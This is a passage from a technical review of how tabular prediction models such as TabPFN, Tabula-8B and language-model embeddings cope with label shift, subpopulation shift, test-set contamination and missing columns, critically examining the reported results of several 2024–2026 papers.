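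The exact correction requires the new outcome rate, which users often don't have. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Label Shift in Tabular In-Context Learning via Test-Time Posterior Adjustment*, propose a method called DistPFN that avoids estimating it. It reduces the influence of the class frequencies in the labelled rows and gives more weight to the model's own prediction, without any retraining. According to an online summary of the paper, the formula is

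adjusted p(y|x) ∝ p_old(y|x)² / p_old(y).

This is the exact correction, but with the model's prediction for each row in place of the unknown p_new(y). With two outcomes, it has the same effect as a partial change of threshold. If 8% of the labelled patients died, it would lower the threshold for predicting death from 50% to 23%.

The adjusted probabilities can be wrong. In the hospital example, the formula raises the older patients' estimated risk from 12% to 17.6%, closer to the true 23%. But it lowers the younger patients' estimated risk from 4% to 2%, although their true risk has risen to 8.4%. The method can improve the choice between classes when the most common class becomes rarer, but it can't replace the exact correction when accurate risk estimates are needed.

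Lee and colleagues tested DistPFN on over 250 datasets with artificial label shift. They report substantial improvements for several TabPFN-based models and no loss of performance when there was no shift. The size of the gain is less certain, because the online summary gives it as both 2.4 and 4.2 points of accuracy for TabPFN v2 under the strongest shift.

### Protecting groups that were rare in the labelled data

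Data can also shift because the mix of groups changes while each group stays the same, which is called subpopulation shift. If Pₖ is the distribution of inputs and outcomes within group k, the whole population is

P = Σₖ πₖ Pₖ,

and only the shares πₖ change. A model with high average accuracy can then do badly if many of the new cases belong to a group that was rare among its labelled rows.

Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, trace this problem to the way TabPFN-3 uses its labelled rows. For each query, TabPFN-3 spreads a total weight of 1 over the labelled rows, and the probability of a class is the total weight on its rows. In a simulation, two groups each made up 45% of the labelled rows and two others 5% each. TabPFN-3 typically put 97% of the weight on rows from the query's own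 group when that group was large, but only 23% when it was small.

Their remedy, DR-TFM, works in three steps:

1. It groups the labelled rows of each class by how similar they look to TabPFN, so nobody has to say which groups matter.
2. It sets some labelled rows aside and measures the model's loss Lₖ on each estimated group.
3. It trains a small part of the network, which controls how TabPFN weights the labelled rows, to minimise the loss under the worst possible mix of groups:

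min over θ of max over q of Σₖ qₖ Lₖ(θ),

where θ is the part being trained and q is a set of group shares. The worst mix consists entirely of the group with the largest loss, so this is Group DRO, which gave no benefit to ordinary networks on TableShift. It changes only 8,320 of TabPFN-3's weights, or 0.016%. In the simulation, the typical weight on a small group's own rows rose to 56%.

A second version replaces the estimated groups with subsets of the labelled rows. It takes TabPFN's predictions from each subset and trains the same small part to do well under mixtures of them.

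Kim and colleagues tested both versions on predicting income from census data for Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan. They combined each binary attribute with the outcome to form four groups. For sex, the groups would be high-earning women, low-earning women, high-earning men and low-earning men. The table gives the worst group's accuracy in percent, averaged over attributes.

| Labelled data → test data | XGBoost | TabPFN-3 | Adapted, estimated groups | Adapted, subsets |
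|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona → Arizona | 59.0 | 59.9 | 70.4 | 69.3 |
| Massachusetts → Massachusetts | 76.4 | 77.0 | 70.9 | 72.8 |
| Michigan → Michigan | 62.8 | 63.5 | 71.9 | 71.4 |
| **Average within states** | 66.1 | 66.8 | 71.1 | 71.2 |
| Arizona → Massachusetts | 62.0 | 61.6 | 69.7 | 73.8 |
| Massachusetts → Michigan | 72.0 | 71.9 | 66.4 | 70.5 |
| Michigan → Arizona | 59.0 | 59.1 | 68.8 | 71.4 |
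| **Average between states** | 64.3 | 64.2 | 68.3 | 71.9 |

Without adaptation, TabPFN-3 was only slightly ahead of XGBoost within states and had no lead between states. Adaptation raised the average by 4 to 8 points, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it by less than one point, so the objective matters more than the extra training. The best competing method without pretraining, which reweights the labelled rows, averaged 69.0% within states and 65.2% between states.

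Losses in other groups offset part of this gain. In Arizona, the first version raised the worst group's accuracy by 10.5 points but the average over all four groups by only 0.6. The other three groups must therefore have lost an average of at least 2.7 points. These averages count every group equally, so they don't show how many people would receive a worse prediction.

With labelled data from Massachusetts, adaptation lowered even the worst group's accuracy. TabPFN-3 already did fairly well on every group there, which left less room for improvement. A user would need to know the true groups to notice such a loss, although the method doesn't require them.

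Some of the benefit may come from correcting for label shift rather than from protecting particular groups. Because the outcome helps define the groups, the worst group will often be people with the rarer outcome, and a lower threshold alone would help them. DistPFN, which Kim and colleagues also tested, averaged 66.8% within states and 65.1% between them, so its adjustment doesn't account for the gain. An explicit change of threshold might do better.

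The newer TabPFN-3.5 scored only slightly higher than TabPFN-3 on the worst groups, even though it was trained on grouped tables. Its worst-group averages were 67.1% within states and 64.3% between them, compared with 66.8% and 64.2% for TabPFN-3. After adaptation with estimated groups, TabPFN-3.5 reached 72.5% and 71.5%.

### Detecting harmful shift without new labels

Users who can't prevent a loss of accuracy still want to know about it. Labels for new data often arrive late, so Nguyen and colleagues developed CALD, a monitor for TabPFN and TabICL that works without them.

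CALD uses a set of labelled rows from the original source, called the anchor, and a batch of new rows. It first records the model's predictions for the new rows. It then briefly trains the last part of the network to predict the anchor's labels correctly and to make predictions for the new rows that differ from the recorded ones.

If the new rows resemble the anchor, these goals conflict, because training the network to contradict the predictions for the new rows also damages its predictions for the anchor, and the anchor loss stays high. If the new rows look different, the network can change its predictions for them with little effect on the anchor, so the anchor loss falls. An unusually low anchor loss therefore indicates a shift.

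CALD sets its threshold by repeating the procedure on, say, 50 batches from the original source. It raises an alarm when the new batch's anchor loss is lower than 95% of those results.

Nguyen and colleagues called a shift harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points. On six of the seven datasets with harmful shifts, CALD flagged at least 99% of batches when it used whichever of TabPFN and TabICL worked better. With TabPFN alone, it flagged only 19% of batches of tissue slides from a new hospital and 46% of batches of bird photographs with unusual backgrounds.

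Harmless shifts were a bigger problem on ordinary tables. With TabPFN, CALD raised false alarms for at least 92% of batches on three of the five tables where the shift was harmless. In one, the labelled data cover emergency hospital admissions and the new data cover planned ones. The anchor loss ended near 0.75 for familiar batches and near 0.4 for planned admissions, so CALD raised a clear alarm, but TabPFN was 2.3 points more accurate on the planned admissions. On another of the three, the bank data, TabPFN lost 4.4 points of accuracy, so whether that alarm was false depends on how large a loss counts as harmful.

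A formula in the paper explains why such errors are hard to avoid:

loss of accuracy = E[(r − 1) × error],

where the average is over the original data, error is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, and r is how much more common a case is in the new data. Suppose a model gets 20% of cases wrong, and those cases become 1.5 times as common. Accuracy then falls by 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 points. Changes among the cases it gets right have no effect on accuracy, but they still make the new data look different, and CALD can react to them.

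### Where the guarantee stops

CALD's guarantee against false alarms applies only to batches whose inputs come from the original distribution, so it doesn't cover harmless shifts. For those batches, the chance of an alarm is at most about 7% with a 5% threshold and 50 calibration batches. The guarantee also requires the user to fix all settings in advance, but the researchers used known OOD data to help choose the training settings behind the detection rates above. Nguyen and colleagues report that a fixed setting performs similarly on average.

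They also prove that a sufficiently extreme shift lowers the anchor loss. The proof's condition failed on all ten datasets where they checked it, so the evidence that CALD detects more moderate shifts comes from experiments.

Pure label shift is outside the method's scope. It may or may not change the inputs enough to cause an alarm. At the invented hospital with label shift, the death rate doubled while the share of older patients rose only from 50% to 52%, so a monitor would have little to detect.

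Concept shift is impossible to detect from inputs alone. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) includes a review of another study of TabPFN monitoring, apparently by an AI agent, which reached the same conclusion. That study also found that signals from inside the network detected covariate shift no better than tests that apply to any model.

Comparing predictions with outcomes would quickly reveal the problem. Among 500 patients under 65 at the hypothetical hospital with concept shift, the model would predict 20 deaths, but about 45 would occur.

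## Language models applied to tables

A language model receives each row of a table as text, so it can read the column names, which TabPFN and most similar networks cannot do. The usual template repeats "The [column name] is [value]", so a patient's row becomes "The age is 42. The albumin is 31. The heart rate is 96." The user adds a question about the outcome and a list of possible answers. For in-context learning, the user also puts labelled rows in the same format at the start of the prompt.

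The names might help under distribution shift. For example, a language model trained on medical texts could give less weight to the misleading link between albumin and death in the Dresden records.

The text description of a row can also include where the row comes from. In the earlier smoking example, no model could distinguish identical rows from regions with different smoking rates. If each description includes "The state is Kentucky" or "The state is Utah", the rows are no longer identical, and a language model may already have learned that more people smoke in Kentucky.

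This can only work if the relevant knowledge appears in text. The Dresden staff's habit of entering room air as 21% oxygen probably doesn't.

### Tabula-8B on unfamiliar tables

*Large Scale Transfer Learning for Tabular Data via Language Modeling* (Gardner, Perdomo and Schmidt, 2024) introduces Tabula-8B, a language model designed to predict any column of any table. Tabula-8B is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3-8B, Meta's open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. It was trained on tables from T4, a collection of about 4 million that the researchers filtered from 627 million found on web pages and GitHub.

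For each training table, a program picked one suitable column at random as the outcome, and the model learned to predict that column's value from the rest of the row. The model could also use earlier rows of the same table, but not rows of other tables, and this taught it to learn from labelled examples. In a smaller experiment, a model trained without access to earlier rows did not benefit from extra examples in the prompt, and larger numbers of them lowered its accuracy.

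The researchers tested Tabula-8B on 329 public datasets. When the outcome was a quantity, they divided its values into quartiles and asked the model to choose one. Zero-shot accuracy was on average 17 percentage points above random guessing. With 1 to 32 labelled examples, Tabula-8B was 5 to 15 percentage points more accurate than XGBoost and TabPFN trained on the same examples.

That is very little data for boosted trees. Tabula-8B's lead began to shrink beyond 32 examples, and its input limit of 8,192 tokens prevents it from taking many more. In a separate experiment on 32 of the datasets, XGBoost models trained on all the available rows were more accurate than Tabula-8B with up to 32 examples. Tabula-8B is therefore mainly useful when there is almost no labelled data.

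When Gardner and colleagues replaced the column names with "X1", "X2" and so on, Tabula-8B's accuracy fell by 3 to 5 points with 16 examples but hardly changed with 32. Even without the names, it stayed ahead of XGBoost and TabPFN. The researchers suggest that the model relies more on the values as the number of examples grows. If so, giving it more rows from Dresden could make it more likely to learn Dresden's misleading albumin pattern.

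None of these tests involves a distribution shift within a task. Suppose Tabula-8B has never been trained on intensive-care data, and it uses 32 labelled patients from Dresden to predict deaths among other Dresden patients. It has generalised to a new table, but the labelled and test patients still come from the same source. A test of robustness would use the same 32 Dresden patients to predict deaths among patients in Boston. A model could do very well on the first test and still lose as much accuracy as XGBoost on the second.

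### How much better than the most common answer?

Gorla and Puduppully (2026), in *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, questioned whether Tabula-8B had generalised even to new tables. They re-examined it on 165 datasets from UniPredict, the largest of the five benchmarks in the original evaluation, giving it four labelled examples each time. Their baseline was always choosing the most common class in the test data, rather than guessing at random.

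Comparing a model's accuracy with random guessing can make the model look better than it is when classes are unbalanced. On a stroke dataset, Tabula-8B was right 94.9% of the time, 45 points better than random guessing but no better than predicting "no stroke" for everyone, because 94.9% of the people in the test data had no stroke.

| Task | Datasets | Median gain over the most common class (points) | Datasets with no gain |
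|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes | 64 | 2.5 | 30 |
| Several classes | 55 | −0.3 | 30 |
| Quartiles | 46 | 32.6 | 5 |

Most of the success is on quartile tasks, and 11 of the 20 datasets with the highest accuracy are about stock prices. In a typical task, the model has to predict which quartile a day's closing price falls in, given the opening price, the day's high and low, and an adjusted closing price that is often the same as the closing price. Such tasks require hardly any learning about tables.

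The comparison is slightly unfair to Tabula-8B on ordinary classification, because the baseline uses the most common class in the test data, which the model isn't given. In a table where 60% of rows belong to one class, four random rows contain a majority of that class only 48% of the time, so a baseline limited to the same four rows would do worse. Still, a median gain of 2.5 points is small, and anyone who knows the overall outcome rate could match Tabula-8B on about half of these datasets without a model.

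### Instruction tuning without tables

Gorla and Puduppully also tested how much training on tables had improved Tabula-8B. They fine-tuned the same base model, Llama 3-8B, on about 50,000 general instructions without tables, and named the result Alpaca after the instruction dataset. The table below gives average accuracy on the 119 binary and multiclass datasets. The row for always predicting the most common class was calculated from the published gains.

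| Method | Accuracy | Gain over the most common class (points) | Share of Tabula-8B's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-8B | 47.7% | −9.4 | 75% |
| Most common class | 57.0% | 0 | 90% |
| Alpaca | 58.6% | 1.6 | 92% |
| Tabula-8B | 63.5% | 6.5 | 100% |

The paper's abstract reports that instruction tuning recovers 92.2% of Tabula-8B's performance on these tasks. Always choosing the most common class recovers 90%, so this figure is weaker evidence against Tabula-8B than it appears. Alpaca's gain over that baseline is only a quarter of Tabula-8B's. However, Alpaca closed 69% of the gap between Llama 3-8B and Tabula-8B, so most of Tabula-8B's improvement over Llama 3-8B probably came from learning to answer in the required format.

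For quartile tasks, the researchers trained Alpaca on 10,000 more examples from 20 quartile datasets and tested it on the other 26. On the 12 stock and financial datasets, it beat always guessing the most common class by an average of 48.2 points, compared with 66.1 for Tabula-8B. On the other 14, the two models' gains were about equal (6.7 and 6.5 points). Gorla and Puduppully attribute Alpaca's success after this training to familiarity with the answer format, but the 10,000 examples were rows of tables, so the model may also have learned something about predicting from tables. The result is clearer evidence that, outside finance, a small amount of such training can match Tabula-8B's much larger amount.

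### Test data in the training tables

Contamination is a different problem. Gorla and Puduppully searched T4 for rows from the datasets where Tabula-8B did best, and found some form of overlap for eight of the top ten. T4 contains all 753 rows of a dataset on women's employment, including the answers, under slightly different column names. Some Bitcoin prices appear in up to four places in T4, each time with the closing price the model has to predict. In a dataset about Pokémon, all 98 characters that Alpaca misclassified are in T4 with their correct types.

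The employment data don't establish that Tabula-8B had seen every test row with its label, although Gorla and Puduppully conclude that it had. Training used only about 8 billion of T4's 100 billion tokens, and no table more than once. If the selection was random, a table with one copy in T4 had roughly an 8% chance of being included, and a table with four copies about 28%. Even if the table was included, the program might have chosen a different column as the outcome. Llama 3-8B could also have learned the data earlier, but Alpaca started from the same model and would have the same advantage.

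The peloton-data dataset is a less clear case of leakage. The model is given the date of a workout and has to name the day of the week. None of the dataset's rows turned up in T4, but a search for one date together with its weekday returned 844 matches in unrelated tables. Gorla and Puduppully count this as leakage because the model can recall the weekday without calculating it. But recalling that 30 November 2021 was a Tuesday isn't memorisation of the test set, even though it is poor evidence of reasoning about tables. The fact is useful for any table with dates, much as CLIP's knowledge of sketches is useful for new sketches.

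Gardner and colleagues had themselves estimated that at most a third of their test datasets might be in T4, and had found that Tabula-8B's lead over XGBoost was larger on the rest. This partly answers the criticism, but their check matched column names, so it could have missed copies with renamed columns, such as the copy of the employment data.

Contamination is also likely in general-purpose language models, because the best-known tables have been in textbooks and code repositories for decades. Garnelo and Czarnecki devised a test for it in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026). They gave Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, labelled rows from every class except one, and asked it to classify rows from the held-out class. A method that learns only from the labelled rows scores zero, because it never predicts a class absent from them. Claude correctly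 classified almost all the held-out rows in two classic datasets, on iris flowers and breast cancer, and many in two others.

They interpret this as memorisation, which is plausible. But Claude could also have assigned the test rows to a different class because they looked unlike the labelled ones. With only two classes, that would always give the right answer.

Together, these findings undermine Tabula-8B's average score as evidence that it reasons well about unfamiliar tables. They don't refute its lead over XGBoost and TabPFN with equally few examples, because Gorla and Puduppully's main comparisons include neither. They also cover only half of the original datasets and don't test whether column names help when the data shift.

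### Language-model embeddings under shifts between US states

Zeng and colleagues tested this in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*. They used a language model, e5-Mistral-7B-Instruct, only to turn the text of each row into an embedding, a vector of 4,096 numbers that represents its meaning. They then trained a small neural network to predict the outcome from these vectors, leaving the language model unchanged.

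Using data from the American Community Survey, the researchers trained models for three tasks on data from each of 51 places and tested them on data from each of the other 50, for a total of 7,650 source-target pairs. They compared 22 methods in 261,000 configurations. Most methods used 20,000 training rows from the source. Concept shift caused most of the large drops in performance.

They measured success by macro F1, which averages a score for each of the two classes so that the rarer one counts equally. They then counted how often each method was best, but only in decisive cases, where the best method beat the second best by more than one point:

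share of wins = decisive pairs in which the method is best / all decisive pairs.

The table gives this share for a small network on embeddings, compared with methods that use the ordinary columns.

| Task | Trained on the source state | Also fine-tuned on 32 target rows |
|---|---|---|
| Income of at least $50,000 | 85% | 86% |
| Moved in the past year | 78% | 86% |
| Public health insurance | 45% | 56% |

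These percentages leave out all the close cases. If 400 of the 2,550 income pairs were decisive and embeddings won 340 of them, their share would be 85%, but XGBoost could still be half a point ahead in each of the other 2,150. The rule may also put boosted trees at a disadvantage because the study includes three kinds, which often score about the same. When one is best, another may well be within a point of it, so the case doesn't count as decisive.

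On the 500 pairs per task with the strongest concept shift, using embeddings instead of ordinary columns raised the small network's average score by 2.4 points for income and 9.9 for moving house, enough to beat XGBoost on both tasks. For public insurance, embeddings lowered the network's average score, but fine-tuning on 32 people from the target state then raised it by 5.4 points, to 2.2 points above XGBoost. Over all 2,550 insurance pairs, fine-tuning added only 1.2 points on average, so it helped most where concept shift was strong.

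### Who had the target labels?

Even the results in the column for models trained on the source state depend on some labels from the target state. For each pair, Zeng and colleagues used 32 labelled target rows to choose every tuned method's settings, and they describe this choice as near-oracle. The results therefore don't apply to a user with no labels from the target state. The choice must also have been noisy, because with 32 rows the standard error of an accuracy of 75% is about 8 points, more than most of the differences the study reports.

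Fine-tuning used another 32 target rows, for a total of 64. To check whether the extra labels alone explained the improvement, the researchers also tried using all 64 to choose settings. Using 32 for fine-tuning and 32 to choose settings worked significantly better for moving house and public insurance, but only marginally better for income.

The boosted trees were not trained on any target rows. In WhyShift, adding 250 labelled examples from Puerto Rico to the training data improved accuracy there, so the trees might also have improved with the 32 target rows. A neural network on ordinary columns received the same fine-tuning as the embedding network, so comparing those two is a fairer test of the value of embeddings.

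TabPFN was at a larger disadvantage because Zeng and colleagues used its first version with 1,024 source rows, about the most it could handle, while the embedding network had 20,000. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini received 32 labelled target rows in its prompt and no source data. Embeddings beat both by a wide margin. Current versions of TabPFN accept a million rows, and this study can't show how they would compare.

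The study also doesn't show that embeddings reduce the shift gap, because it reports scores only from the target states. The embedding network may be a better predictor everywhere, as BERT was on SQuAD.

It is also unclear what knowledge the network used. Each row's text included the name of the state, but all the training rows for a given pair came from one state, so the network could not learn from them how a different name should change its predictions. The researchers also tried adding the "Economy" section of each state's Wikipedia article, or a description of the state written by GPT-4. After fine-tuning, both additions improved predictions about public insurance and worsened predictions about moving house. The Wikipedia text raised the insurance score by 1.4 points on average. If general knowledge about places can correct for missing columns, the researchers haven't yet found a reliable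 way to use it.

### Columns missing at test time

Tables can also change because a column disappears, for example when a sensor breaks or a hospital stops ordering a test. Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025) tested this on 12 datasets in *TabFSBench*. They trained models on all the columns, then removed some at test time and filled each missing column with its average, or with its most common value if it was categorical.

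The next table shows results for the four datasets with two classes. TabLLM and UniPredict (which shares its name with the benchmark above) are language models adapted to tables, while Llama 3-8B is general-purpose. Losses are relative to each model's accuracy with every column, and ranks are out of 24 models.

| Model | Rank, all columns | Loss, 40% missing | Loss, 80% missing | Rank, 80% missing | Loss, all missing |
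|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 2 | 10.5% | 23.8% | 5 | 33.2% |
| XGBoost | 3 | 21.8% | 32.8% | 24 | 37.5% |
| Llama 3-8B | 6 | 11.8% | 24.4% | 13 | 35.1% |
| TabPFN | 7 | 11.8% | 23.5% | 12 | 30.9% |
| TabLLM | 9 | 4.2% | 6.6% | 1 | 8.0% |
| UniPredict | 15 | 3.8% | 7.4% | 2 | 9.4% |

The two tabular language models lose far less performance than the other models and rank highest when most columns are missing, which Cheng and colleagues see as a sign of the models' potential. TabPFN, pretrained on synthetic tables, and Llama 3-8B, trained on general text, both lose about as much as CatBoost, so neither kind of training gave clear protection here.

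The last column suggests a less favorable explanation, that TabLLM gains little from the columns and so loses little when they are missing. Once the researchers replace every column with a constant, all the rows are identical, and a model can do no better than choose the most common class for all of them. TabLLM loses only 8% of its accuracy when this happens. With all its columns, it must therefore have been at most about 9% better, on average, than always choosing the most common class, unless its text still contained some other information. This can't fully explain the results, because TabLLM and UniPredict also ranked third and fourth on the datasets with several classes when no columns were missing. But those datasets include iris, whose labels a language model may have learned in pretraining.

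Filling in averages also removes an advantage of text, since a user could leave out the sentence about a missing column. Gardner and colleagues tested Tabula-8B on 32 datasets, leaving up to five columns out of the text. Its accuracy fell about as fast as that of an XGBoost model trained to handle missing values, or slightly more slowly.

### Newer language models and whole tables

The models in these experiments are small and old by current standards, but a newer one also had trouble learning from tables. In addition to their memorisation test, Garnelo and Czarnecki gave Claude Opus 4.6 entire small tables as text, with no tools, and asked it to classify the test rows in one go. It averaged 0.42 on the 11 datasets they kept, where 0 means doing as well as always choosing the most common class and 1 means matching the best conventional method.

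Claude's main difficulty was the number of columns. The researchers replaced each dataset's columns with varying numbers of random mixtures of those columns, which roughly preserves the information. Eight conventional methods did as well or better with more columns, while Claude did worse. With 16 or more, Claude was usually no better than choosing the most common class. It could still read the table, since it could find and copy an answer hidden among 60 columns.

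Mixing the columns also destroys their meaning, so this experiment measures learning from numbers without the knowledge that might help under shift. It also doesn't let the model write code to train a conventional method, as many people would now do. Garnelo and Czarnecki develop a rival tabular model, Nexus, and note that their findings may not hold for later language models.

If language models know about columns but learn poorly from numbers, it may work better to pass their knowledge to a conventional model. Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Know but Don't Say*, did this for linear and logistic regression. They gave an open-weight model the start of a sentence such as "The impact of age on income is" and recorded the probabilities P⁺ and P⁻ that the next word would be "positive" or "negative". From these they calculated

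score = ln(P⁺ / P⁻).

If the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.1, the score is 1.1. The average score over ten wordings becomes the regression's starting estimate of the column's effect, and the spread between wordings determines how easily the data can change that estimate.

The researchers created covariate shift in 15 datasets by removing certain categories or ranges of values, such as one age group, from the training rows. They tested on a random sample of the original data. The table shows ROC-AUC for four of the datasets. The generic starting estimate assumes that every effect is probably small and uses no knowledge of the columns.

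| Dataset | Shifted training data | Same, generic starting estimates | Same, language-model estimates | Representative training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.414 | 0.510 | 0.745 | 0.809 |
| Kidney disease | 0.822 | 0.715 | 0.901 | 0.993 |
| Head and neck cancer | 0.542 | 0.567 | 0.696 | 0.998 |
| Bank marketing | 0.780 | 0.780 | 0.652 | 0.878 |

On average, the language model's estimates recovered 42% of the performance lost to the shift. That average counts harmful results as zero, and counting them as losses lowers it to about 34%. On that basis, generic estimates recovered about 11%, so most of the benefit came from knowledge of the columns. The cancer data had never been public, so the improvement there can't be due to memorised rows.

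The method worked best where a column has a similar effect everywhere, as education has on income. It failed for bank marketing, where the effects depend on the campaign. It also failed for a power plant, where generic estimates removed nearly all the loss and the language model's estimates removed 1%. Predicting outcomes directly with the same kind of language model did worse than the method on 13 of the 15 datasets. Rezaeimanesh and colleagues did not compare their method with boosted trees or TabPFN, so it might improve on a weak regression without beating the best alternatives.

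Their method assumes that a language model can recognise a wrong relation. Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues (2026) later tested this assumption more directly in *INCONVENIENT*. They selected training rows from 200 datasets so that a column's apparent effect became too strong, too weak or reversed, much like albumin's in Dresden. Boosted trees, TabPFN and the other methods all lost an average of 0.18 to 0.24 ROC-AUC when tested on representative data, although the researchers had kept only samples that caused a loss of at least 0.1.

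They then showed Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, the distorted effects from 300 of these samples and asked which looked suspicious. Its five choices included 37.4% of the five columns whose effects had changed most, compared with 16.8% for random choices. It did best on exaggerated effects (42.7%) and less well on reversed ones (36.7%). Some of this success may come from picking unusually large numbers, which requires no knowledge of the subject. The experiment tested only detection, so it doesn't show whether a language model would make better predictions from the same biased rows.
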